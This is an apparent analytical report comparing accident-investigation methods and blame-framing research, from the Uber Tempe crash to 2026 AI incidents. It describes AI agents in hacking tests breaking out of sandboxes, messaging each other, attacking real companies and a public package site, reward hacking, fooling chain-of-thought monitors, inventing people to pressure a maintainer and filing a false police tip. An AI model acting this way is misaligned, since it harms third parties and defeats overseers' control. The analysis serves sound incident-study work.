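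Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or a whole organisation. To keep something safe, it needs four things:

- a suitable goal
- a way to act
- an accurate enough picture of what it controls
- feedback that keeps the picture up to date

A driver wants to stay in her lane, has a steering wheel, knows roughly where the car is and can see the road. If someone paints over the windscreen, she will crash even if she drives well and the car is otherwise sound.

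Leveson's accident method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies this model to a particular event. The analyst draws the controllers in a hierarchy, from government down to the front line, then identifies each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, and why those actions seemed right at the time.

Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies human error, contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new one, in which it is the starting point (Dekker, 2017). His rule is that investigators have not finished until they understand why an action made sense to the person who took it, given what that person knew, wanted and was paying attention to. Investigators can understand an action in this way without approving of it.

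### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at 45 mph on a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, as Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her and kept tracking her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, the braking needed exceeded its limits. Uber had designed the system not to make an emergency stop in that situation and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

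That person, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

| | What the NTSB found | What it recommended | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she did not watch the road or the driving system because of her phone | Nothing | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
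| Uber | Contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against inattention | Finish setting up a safety management system | No charge |
| Arizona | Contributing factor: insufficient oversight of testing | Make developers apply to test, and have experts review the applications | No charge |
| Herzberg | Contributing factor: crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Nothing | None |

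The NTSB traced all of Uber's contributing factors to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency.

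Visual Expert, a site about human perception in accidents, found the board's conclusion surprising. It argued that if people are known to be bad at watching automation, their inattention is a strange thing to name as the probable cause. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* also questions whether anyone could fairly be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB found that an attentive operator in Vasquez's place would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

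The NTSB put Vasquez's distraction in the main clause and Uber's failures in the next sentence, which makes her look like the culprit in a report that disclaims blame. It could have accepted both points by listing her distraction and the company's failures together. Its recommendations better show what it thought would save lives. It addressed all six to organisations, including the federal road safety regulator and an association of state motor vehicle officials. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman calling the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

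Prosecutors, unlike the investigators, had to decide whether they could prove a crime. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In September 2020, after the report, prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A judge can reduce her conviction to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

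It is unclear how much the board's finding influenced the case. Motor Authority, citing a local television station, reported that prosecutors did not bring more serious charges because the NTSB had named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause. That would be an odd reason for leniency, since the finding counts against her. It would make more sense as a reason not to charge Uber, but the county attorney decided that before the board issued its finding. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury decided what the company owed them.

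### The July attack as a failure of control

The July agents had an inaccurate understanding of their scorer, as the Uber car's driving system did of the road. In Leveson's terms, each agent was a controller whose goal was to pass and which could act by running commands. It wrongly believed that the scorer would check how it had obtained the flag, and it had no feedback to correct this mistake because the scorer would return nothing during the agent's run. Some agents set traps for the scorer to try to get the missing feedback.

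OpenAI's people and systems were meant to control the agents. The table lists the main failures at that level, with the reasons OpenAI gave or that its reports suggest.

| Part of OpenAI | What went wrong | Why it may have made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewarded agents that had probed the test system or used unapproved channels | A clever shortcut is sometimes what developers want, so the boundary is hard to draw |
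| Test design | Included tasks that might be unsolvable, and let some agents work far longer than its public products allow | The aim was to find the upper limit of the models' ability |
| Sandbox | Gave many test runs the same login to a package service that could reach the internet | Agents needed software, and an internal service seemed safer than direct access |
| Monitoring | Left the chain-of-thought monitors off | OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring its coding agents and many of its training runs |
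| Team that saw the signs in May | Its knowledge did not reach the leaders of the July response | OpenAI has not explained this |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Advised that the run need not stop | OpenAI has not explained this, but agents taking a hacking test can be expected to behave like hackers |
| Leaders of the July response | Did not recognise the message board before tests resumed | They had closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service |

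Two of these failures made each other worse. The on-call staff had learned about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later had not. They correctly treated the outage as a break-in to one service and repaired that service. If they had known that agents were using the service to talk to one another, they might have asked whether the agents could do the same with the rebuilt version.

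Reason's model draws attention to the package service because two seemingly separate defences depended on it. OpenAI wanted to keep agents off the internet and away from one another, but the agents used the service to reach the internet and to post messages to one another. OpenAI has since concluded that its safeguards need to work independently, so that defeating one does not defeat the rest.

Rasmussen's idea of drift is harder to apply. OpenAI wrote that its sandbox rules balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time, which describes a trade-off but isn't evidence that safeguards weakened under pressure. Investigators would need internal messages or earlier versions of the rules to show drift. The agents' behaviour during training is a closer match, at least as an analogy. They probed the test system more and more often because probing sometimes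 earned a reward and nobody stopped them.

### What an account of the agents' motives leaves out

METR established what the agents were trying to do, but its agreement excluded OpenAI's investigation and repair plans. Its report explains why the agents went to Hugging Face, but not why they were still able to go there two weeks after an alert about the same kind of test.

Explaining the attack by the agents' motives also makes it seem more inevitable than it was. Agents that knew how OpenAI's scorer worked would probably still have cheated, but they would have had little reason to break into another company. They would have had even less reason if they could have reported an impossible task and stopped without penalty. The motive that METR identified was dangerous partly because the agents misunderstood the scorer and had been given impossible tasks.

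With a different goal, the same agents could also have found the same holes and left them alone, as a few did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is an objection to relying on stronger sandboxes, but it is consistent with Leveson's method, which counts an unsuitable goal as one way control can fail.

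OpenAI is making both kinds of repair. It plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and either asking for help or stopping. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses what seems to have been the default on 27 June, when the run would continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

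### Hindsight

The warnings look obvious now that everyone knows what followed, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some people how the war had ended, but he varied the ending. People tended to think the ending they had heard had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

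To judge the on-call staff of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many alerts they received that month, how many came from security tests, and how many of those turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published these numbers. Letting the run continue was an understandable mistake if the staff had seen fifty similar alerts prove harmless, but a much worse one if this was the first time agents had used an internal service to move through the network.

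However, the staff's own investigation had already found the message board and the movement through the network. They needed hindsight only to learn about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was right about the attack when it wrote that it could see the significance of early signals "with the benefit of hindsight", but the staff knew enough at the time to see that a closer look was needed.

People also tend to blame other people's mistakes on character and overlook the situation, which psychologists call attribution error. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss both biases in safety management and warn that people often explain an accident in a way that fits what they already believed. Someone who already thought that AI companies were reckless, or that AI models were uncontrollable, will see the decision of 27 June as confirmation.

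### Finding what the method looks for

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated accidents as complicated but basically linear chains of causes. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of the model they use, and that these causes then become the list of things to fix. They didn't study investigators at work, and an experienced investigator may ignore the manual, so the study is better evidence of what the manuals encourage than of what investigators do.

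The July accounts fit this pattern. METR examined how the agents behaved and reasoned, and found motives. OpenAI's technical report focused on technical lessons, and most of the planned fixes are technical. A prosecutor, by contrast, would look for a person with a guilty mind, and might not find one.

The framework for AI incidents by Ezell and colleagues also has a gap, because its three categories all centre on the agent. An investigator could use them to identify July's rewards, impossible tasks and false beliefs, but would have no obvious category for the decision of 27 June. Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent an aviation method that would cover this decision, because it has separate levels for unsafe supervision and for the organisation as a whole.

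Leveson's method has its own bias. An analyst who looks for control failures at every level will find some, because every large organisation has a few unclear rules and lost messages. To show that a failure mattered, the analyst needs a comparison. OpenAI could check whether earlier security tests had the same shared login and impossible tasks but caused no trouble. If many did, something else must have been different in July, such as the research model's training or the number of agents running at once.

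### Do systems explanations let organisations off?

If everyone's mistake made sense at the time, it can seem that nobody is accountable. "The system failed" can be as evasive as "it went rogue", since people designed and approved the system. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's first post was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that explains its accident by listing contributing factors might raise the same suspicion.

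Safety researchers argue for a just culture, in which organisations should protect people who report honest mistakes but can still discipline those who are reckless or do harm on purpose. To help tell these cases apart, Reason recommended a substitution test, which means asking whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person will do the same. At OpenAI, this test could keep on-call staff from becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for rules that other people wrote.

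The test works less well for managers. If every AI company leaves its monitors off during security tests, any manager would have done the same, but this may only mean that the whole industry is careless. A court faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owner liable, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

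The Tempe investigation is good evidence against the criticism that systems explanations are too lenient on organisations. The NTSB was not looking for a culprit, yet it documented Uber's failures in detail and held a public meeting about them. The prosecutors, who were looking for a culprit, charged only the driver. The criticism is partly right about what happens after the report comes out, because the NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations and Herzberg's family could not have used its conclusions in a lawsuit against Uber. A just culture therefore needs a separate process that can hold the organisation to account.

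An investigation of this kind also needs investigators whom the organisation does not control. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body for serious AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB, which can subpoena a company's records after a crash. METR could study only what OpenAI agreed to show it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

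## Does the wording of an account change whom people blame and what they would fix?

Most people who judge an accident know it only from a news story or an investigator's report, and even an independent investigator has to choose how to word that report. Framing is the choice of which actor, verb and cause to put first. Psychologists test its effects by giving people different versions of a short story and comparing their answers. They have fairly good evidence that wording has a moderate effect on blame. There is less evidence about its effect on what people want to fix, and most of it comes from experiments that changed the facts in a story along with the words.

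### "She toppled the candle"

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. About half read that she "toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth". The others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated her blame at 4.8 on average, compared with 4.0 for the second group. On average, the first group also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 for the second group.

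One objection is that the two versions may not describe the same event. If Mrs Smith toppled the candle, she presumably knocked it, but a candle that toppled may just have been unsteady. Readers with no other information can reasonably treat the verb as evidence of what happened.

To meet this objection, Fausey and Boroditsky used an event that people could watch. They recruited 589 people online to read about the 2004 Super Bowl show, which ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on live television. In one version, Justin Timberlake unfastened a snap and tore her costume. In the other, a snap unfastened and the costume tore. Some participants also watched the last six seconds on video. Those who read the first version assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame, compared with 30% among those who read the second. They also suggested a higher average fine, about $89,000 compared with $58,000. Watching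 the video did not clearly change the effect of the wording. The fines are weaker evidence than the blame ratings because more than half of the suggested fines were zero, perhaps because the question mentioned that a court had dismissed the real one.

In another experiment, 179 students learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high before they decided what she should pay. The choice of verbs changed the average payment by $153, but changing the panel's rating from low to high changed it by $549.

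Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated both candle experiments and got the original results with a large sample of Americans. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the money. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, then tried a wider range of accidents in Croatian and found the effect in only some of them. So the effect may depend on the language and the kind of accident.

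Records of real cases show a similar pattern but can't show what causes it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Trials whose records contained "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, against 57% for "it burned". As they point out, witnesses may have used the more direct wording because the defendant was guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports that explanation. In that study, people who watched an event and thought it was intentional were more likely to describe it with wording like "she toppled it". Zhou, Smith and Lee had the same problem in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, which covers more than 22,000 posts from a forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Posters' use of the passive voice differed with the verdict, but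 people who behaved badly may also write differently.

The experiments with the candle and costume stories compared naming a person with naming nobody. Writers describing an AI incident usually have to choose between naming the company and naming its agents, and these experiments do not show how that choice affects blame.

### Harmful side effects look intentional

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman had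 harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a pair of stories about a lieutenant who doesn't care that his order will put soldiers in the line of fire or, in the other version, take them out of it.

Knobe changed only one word, but that word changed what happened, so his study doesn't test wording the way the candle story does. It matters for incident accounts because people's judgments of the chairman's intention seem to depend partly on how bad the result is. Whether someone acted intentionally is supposed to depend on what they knew and wanted, and the chairman knows and wants the same things in both versions. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some argue that knowingly breaking a rule reveals something about a person's attitude that happening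 to do good does not.

Knobe's result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two successful replications, one of which found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe did. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) asked a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while only 7.5% called the help intentional. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read 16 different stories. Each story had only 26 readers, but that should be enough to detect an effect as large as Knobe's, so the new stories or the different population are more likely explanations than chance.

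Legal training does not remove the effect. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both versions to 36 French judges, of whom 86% called the harm intentional and 11% called the help intentional. The sample is small, and the judges were answering an online questionnaire, not deciding a case.

### A developer in front of a jury

The chairman is told that the harm will happen. Under the Model Penal Code, he has knowledge but not purpose, like the developer who wants only a measurement but is practically certain of a break-in. If a prosecutor asks jurors whether the developer caused the break-in intentionally, Knobe's result suggests that many will say yes, even if the law treats the two mental states differently. Their answer could decide a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. The judge can explain the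 difference, but Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde report that in most studies such instructions did little to help ordinary people tell the legal categories apart.

The jurors' answer could be correct in some countries. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Not as Bad as Painted?* that German criminal law has forms of intention that cover harm a person foresees but doesn't want.

Knobe's experiment does not show that jurors would say a developer intended a harm when she foresaw only a *risk* of it, because the chairman in the experiment was told that the harm would happen. On the published evidence, OpenAI's staff foresaw at most a risk. A defence lawyer in such a case would do well to have the jury consider what the staff knew separately from what they wanted, because jurors who are asked only whether the harm was intentional may base their answer partly on the damage.

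It is less clear whether greater damage makes an act seem more intentional. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde asked 32 other judges about a mayor who builds a road without caring about wildlife. The judges' average agreement that he had intentionally harmed the environment was 5.2 out of 7 when the animals died and 3.3 when they were only temporarily disturbed. But Prochownik and colleagues found that some law students did not regard the temporary disturbance as harm. They wrote new stories in which both versions involved definite harm, such as patients losing a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Among 194 law students and 200 other people, the severity of the harm no longer reliably affected judgments of intention. However, the participants also rated the two levels of harm as fairly similar, so a larger contrast might still have an effect.

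The defendant's character may matter more. In five experiments with 1,446 people, Strohmaier and Kneer described morally good and bad company directors who caused the same kind of harmful side effect (*Are Bad People More Culpable?*). Participants thought the bad directors had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than the good ones. Legal professionals judged them the same way. A callous remark from an executive, quoted near the top of an incident account, could therefore make readers more confident that the company intended the harm, even if the remark was unrelated to the incident.

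### Describing the machine

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein and colleagues (2020) varied how they described an AI system used to make art. When the description was more humanlike, people assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologist. Critics often worry that humanlike language shifts responsibility from people to machines, but this result is more complicated.

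This may not apply to incidents like the one in July, because people may assign blame and credit differently. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for good results if the AI model had learned from the users' own earlier work, but this mostly made no difference to blame for harmful results. OpenAI also had the roles of both artist and technologist. If humanlike language shifted responsibility between those roles, it might move blame from the staff who ran the test to the staff who trained the model, without reducing the company's share.

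Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case much closer to July. In their story, a user, Henry Brown, asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty people rated each one's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and Brown 45. Carro and Lagnado then varied the story in experiments with about 160 people each. Participants rated everyone separately, so the scores in the table need not add up to 100.

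| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user asks for money, the AI chooses hacking, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
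| The user tells the AI to hack the bank, and the developer had released it despite knowing it could suggest such attacks | 88 | 49 | 78 |

People blamed the AI heavily when it chose the crime, but they still blamed the developer. In the fourth version, they blamed the developer more than the AI. They also blamed developers who ignored a danger they had found about as much as developers who had never looked properly, even though criminal law would usually treat the two very differently. However, the user also behaved worse in the version where the developer knew of the danger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

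Adding a developer to the story seems to have reduced the blame given to the user, Brown, probably from about 45 to 36. The 45 comes from the first group of fifty, who read nothing about a political campaign. Brown's blame was 50 in the version just before the developer was added, but that version also said he wanted the money for a campaign, which might have made him look worse. The AI's blame hardly changed between those two versions.

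Another experiment comes closer to testing wording. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The events stayed the same, but Brown's blame fell to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. A technical report that names many pieces of software might similarly lead readers to blame the people involved less. The two-part story had no developer, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company would also receive less blame, as the user did.

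In the versions where Brown asks only for money, the text states that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Carro and Lagnado did not test a version that described the same hacking as a malfunction in a company's product. That wording might have lowered the AI's score considerably. They also note that someone might give an AI a harmful instruction as part of a safety test, and that mentioning the test could change the results. The July attack came out of such a test.

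There is also no general rule that people would rather blame a machine. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated cars more than the humans involved, but also a study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision. In one of their own experiments, they swapped the roles so that an AI asked Brown for money and Brown chose to hack the bank. His blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice.

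### What readers want to fix

Some of the best evidence about remedies comes from research on news coverage of road crashes. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, had about a thousand people read different versions of a news report about a driver who hit a pedestrian. Some changes were as small as adding "by a car" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed", an example given in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020). According to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a summary by the campaign group BikePGH, focusing the text on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%.

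Another version connected the crash to others like it, and its readers supported sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds more strongly. Besides different wording, this version included facts about the wider problem, and people who have just learned that crashes are common on a certain kind of road have a good reason to want the road changed. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of facts affects which remedies people support, but it provides little evidence that a different verb would do the same.

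Choosing which facts to include is also part of framing. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*, advise journalists who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether one was available. The same true detail suggests that the pedestrian was careless if a crosswalk was ten steps away, but that the road was badly designed if the nearest was half a mile off. The NTSB's finding that Elaine Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk in Tempe needs the same context.

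In *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), Derek Heraghty, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae wrote up the same accident in different styles and asked readers what corrective actions they would take. The actions differed with the style. If a report follows one worker step by step towards a mistake, the reader has little to fix except the worker. If it also explains how the supervisor planned the job and why the right tool was missing, the reader has more possible fixes to choose from.

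As in the crash study, the accounts differ in facts as well as style, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Participants also did not have to pay for the corrective actions they proposed, whereas a real manager has to pay for them and may prefer retraining because it is cheap. Even if one style leads people to propose more ambitious actions, those actions might not prevent the next accident.

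Neither experiment concerned AI, but accounts of the July attack could have a similar effect. Readers told only about the agents' motives might favour retraining the models, while those told only about the package service might favour a stronger sandbox.

### From short stories to full evidence

A single verb should matter much less in a trial than in a one-paragraph story, because jurors hear evidence for days and lawyers on each side describe the same event in their own words. The experiment with the blame panel also suggests this, since the panel's rating mattered over three times as much as the wording. Fausey and Boroditsky's video study shows that a description can still influence people who have seen the event, but watching six seconds of a dance routine is very different from hearing a trial. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) warn that people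 are easily drawn to exaggerated stories about the power of language to manipulate.

More evidence is less likely to remove the effect that Knobe found, because his readers already had an exact account of what the chairman knew and cared about. They disagreed with the legal definition of intention or ignored it, and more documents would not have changed that. Courts should therefore worry less about whether a witness says "the agents broke in" or "a break-in occurred" than about how jurors understand the word "intentionally".

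Once regulators have opened an investigation, they can demand documents and question staff, so they need not rely on a company's wording. The wording is more likely to influence them earlier, when they use a company's statement or a news report to decide whether to investigate. Engineers at the company have the logs and can test whether a repair works, so they would soon discover a bad explanation. Engineers at other companies usually have only the published account and may copy whichever fix it emphasises.

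The experiments apply most directly to newspaper readers and voters. Like the participants, they mostly read a few paragraphs written by someone else and form an opinion without looking at the logs. Many legislators are in much the same position when they first hear about an incident.

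## How did the framing of the 2026 incidents affect repairs and policy?

After the July attack, in which AI agents did harm that nobody had ordered, the record for 2026 also includes other such cases reported by Anthropic, Meta, Google and a UK government institute, and an outage for which Amazon disputed a newspaper's account. The organisations explained these events in quite different words, which allows a rough comparison outside the laboratory, although the events themselves also differed. Organisations generally repaired what they could, whatever they named as the cause. In the clearest case of a changed explanation, new evidence also changed the remedy.

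### How each organisation explained its incident

In August, OpenAI emphasised the models' behaviour. It called the attack a "warning shot" and listed four kinds of misalignment, or ways the models' behaviour differed from what their developers wanted: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Much of the repair plan addresses these problems. For example, OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. OpenAI gave less attention to its staff's decisions. It reported that staff let the 27 June run continue, but it did not say why.

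OpenAI's technical report also described the attack as an outlier that came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description fits awkwardly with the term "warning shot", because an outlier is unlikely to happen again. OpenAI may have meant that such events are rare now but will become more common as agents improve.

OpenAI's first announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the tests did have internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published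 a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Most of the repairs Anthropic announced concerned monitoring, test environments and checks on vendors. Its account put less emphasis on Claude's behaviour, but it did say that Mythos 5, in going as far as it had, fell "short of ideal behavior", and it promised more training on that point.

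Tucker reported that Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing after one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company. A misconfiguration would explain how the model could reach the internet, but not why it then hacked the company. Tucker's article mentions no repair by Meta.

Amazon gave a similar explanation, but in response to an accusation. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an Amazon engineer let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, try to fix a problem by itself in December 2025, which disrupted a cloud-cost tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning that someone had set access permissions wrongly, and that the same thing could happen with "any developer tool (AI-powered or not)". It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to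 live systems.

The wrong permissions explain why Kiro could disrupt the system, but not why it chose an action that did. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried something safer first. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to blame only the permissions. Still, review by a second person would probably help whichever explanation is right.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that other organisations have built. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

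AISI listed the agent's persistence first among the causes and stressed that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It then listed its own decisions: it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them to avoid manipulating people, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look unsolvable within the rules. But AISI did not attribute everything to that prompt, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

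AISI plans to repair only its own tests, by tightening limits on internet access, adding live monitoring, and checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. These repairs fit poorly with an explanation that begins with the agent's persistence, but AISI does not train the models and so could not make them less persistent.

### Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first account, described the incidents as a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". In July, Anthropic had written that Claude attacked real targets because Claude believed the targets were part of the exercise. On 9 September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It had also found a fourth incident, from January.

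Some of the new evidence came from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited what they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive to the edits. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

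These results suggest that a prompt with clear limits might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but probably not for Mythos 5. Anthropic named two underlying problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm.

The list of repairs grew as the explanation expanded. By September, Anthropic had added pre-release tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It was also expanding its alignment training and had renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour.

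The first explanation, given in July, could have led to a bad repair. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July. A company that accepted the July explanation and added more monitoring might therefore have added a monitor that was just as easily misled. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

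New evidence explains why Anthropic's account and its remedy changed together better than the new wording does. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, well before it knew of the break-ins, and had found problems in more than 10% of them. Its July account had also promised some extra training. Some of the new evidence probably came from AISI, whose tests showed Mythos 5 attacking real people even when its internet access was deliberate, so a wrong setting could not fully explain the attacks.

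The July account was right about the setting. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been closed off as intended. The mistake was to treat this as a reason to think little was wrong with the models.

Some accounts kept repeating Anthropic's first explanation after the company had lost confidence in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September findings but still said, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Anthropic had just withdrawn that claim about what the model believed. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), likewise attributes the breach to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is dated 1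 September, the day after Anthropic first named the two alignment problems. Engineers elsewhere who rely on such summaries could easily conclude that they only need to check their network settings.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious behaviour. "Unintended" describes what Anthropic wanted, not what caused the actions. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site did not describe a suspect.

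The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. They called the company's delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's title draws attention to what the model did rather than to this delay.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explains the false tip poorly, because Claude had no restriction to work around. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

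Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Switching off access is the safer repair while the cause is uncertain, because it prevents a model from sending anything to the police, whether the model is persistent, careless or badly instructed.

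### Three policy responses

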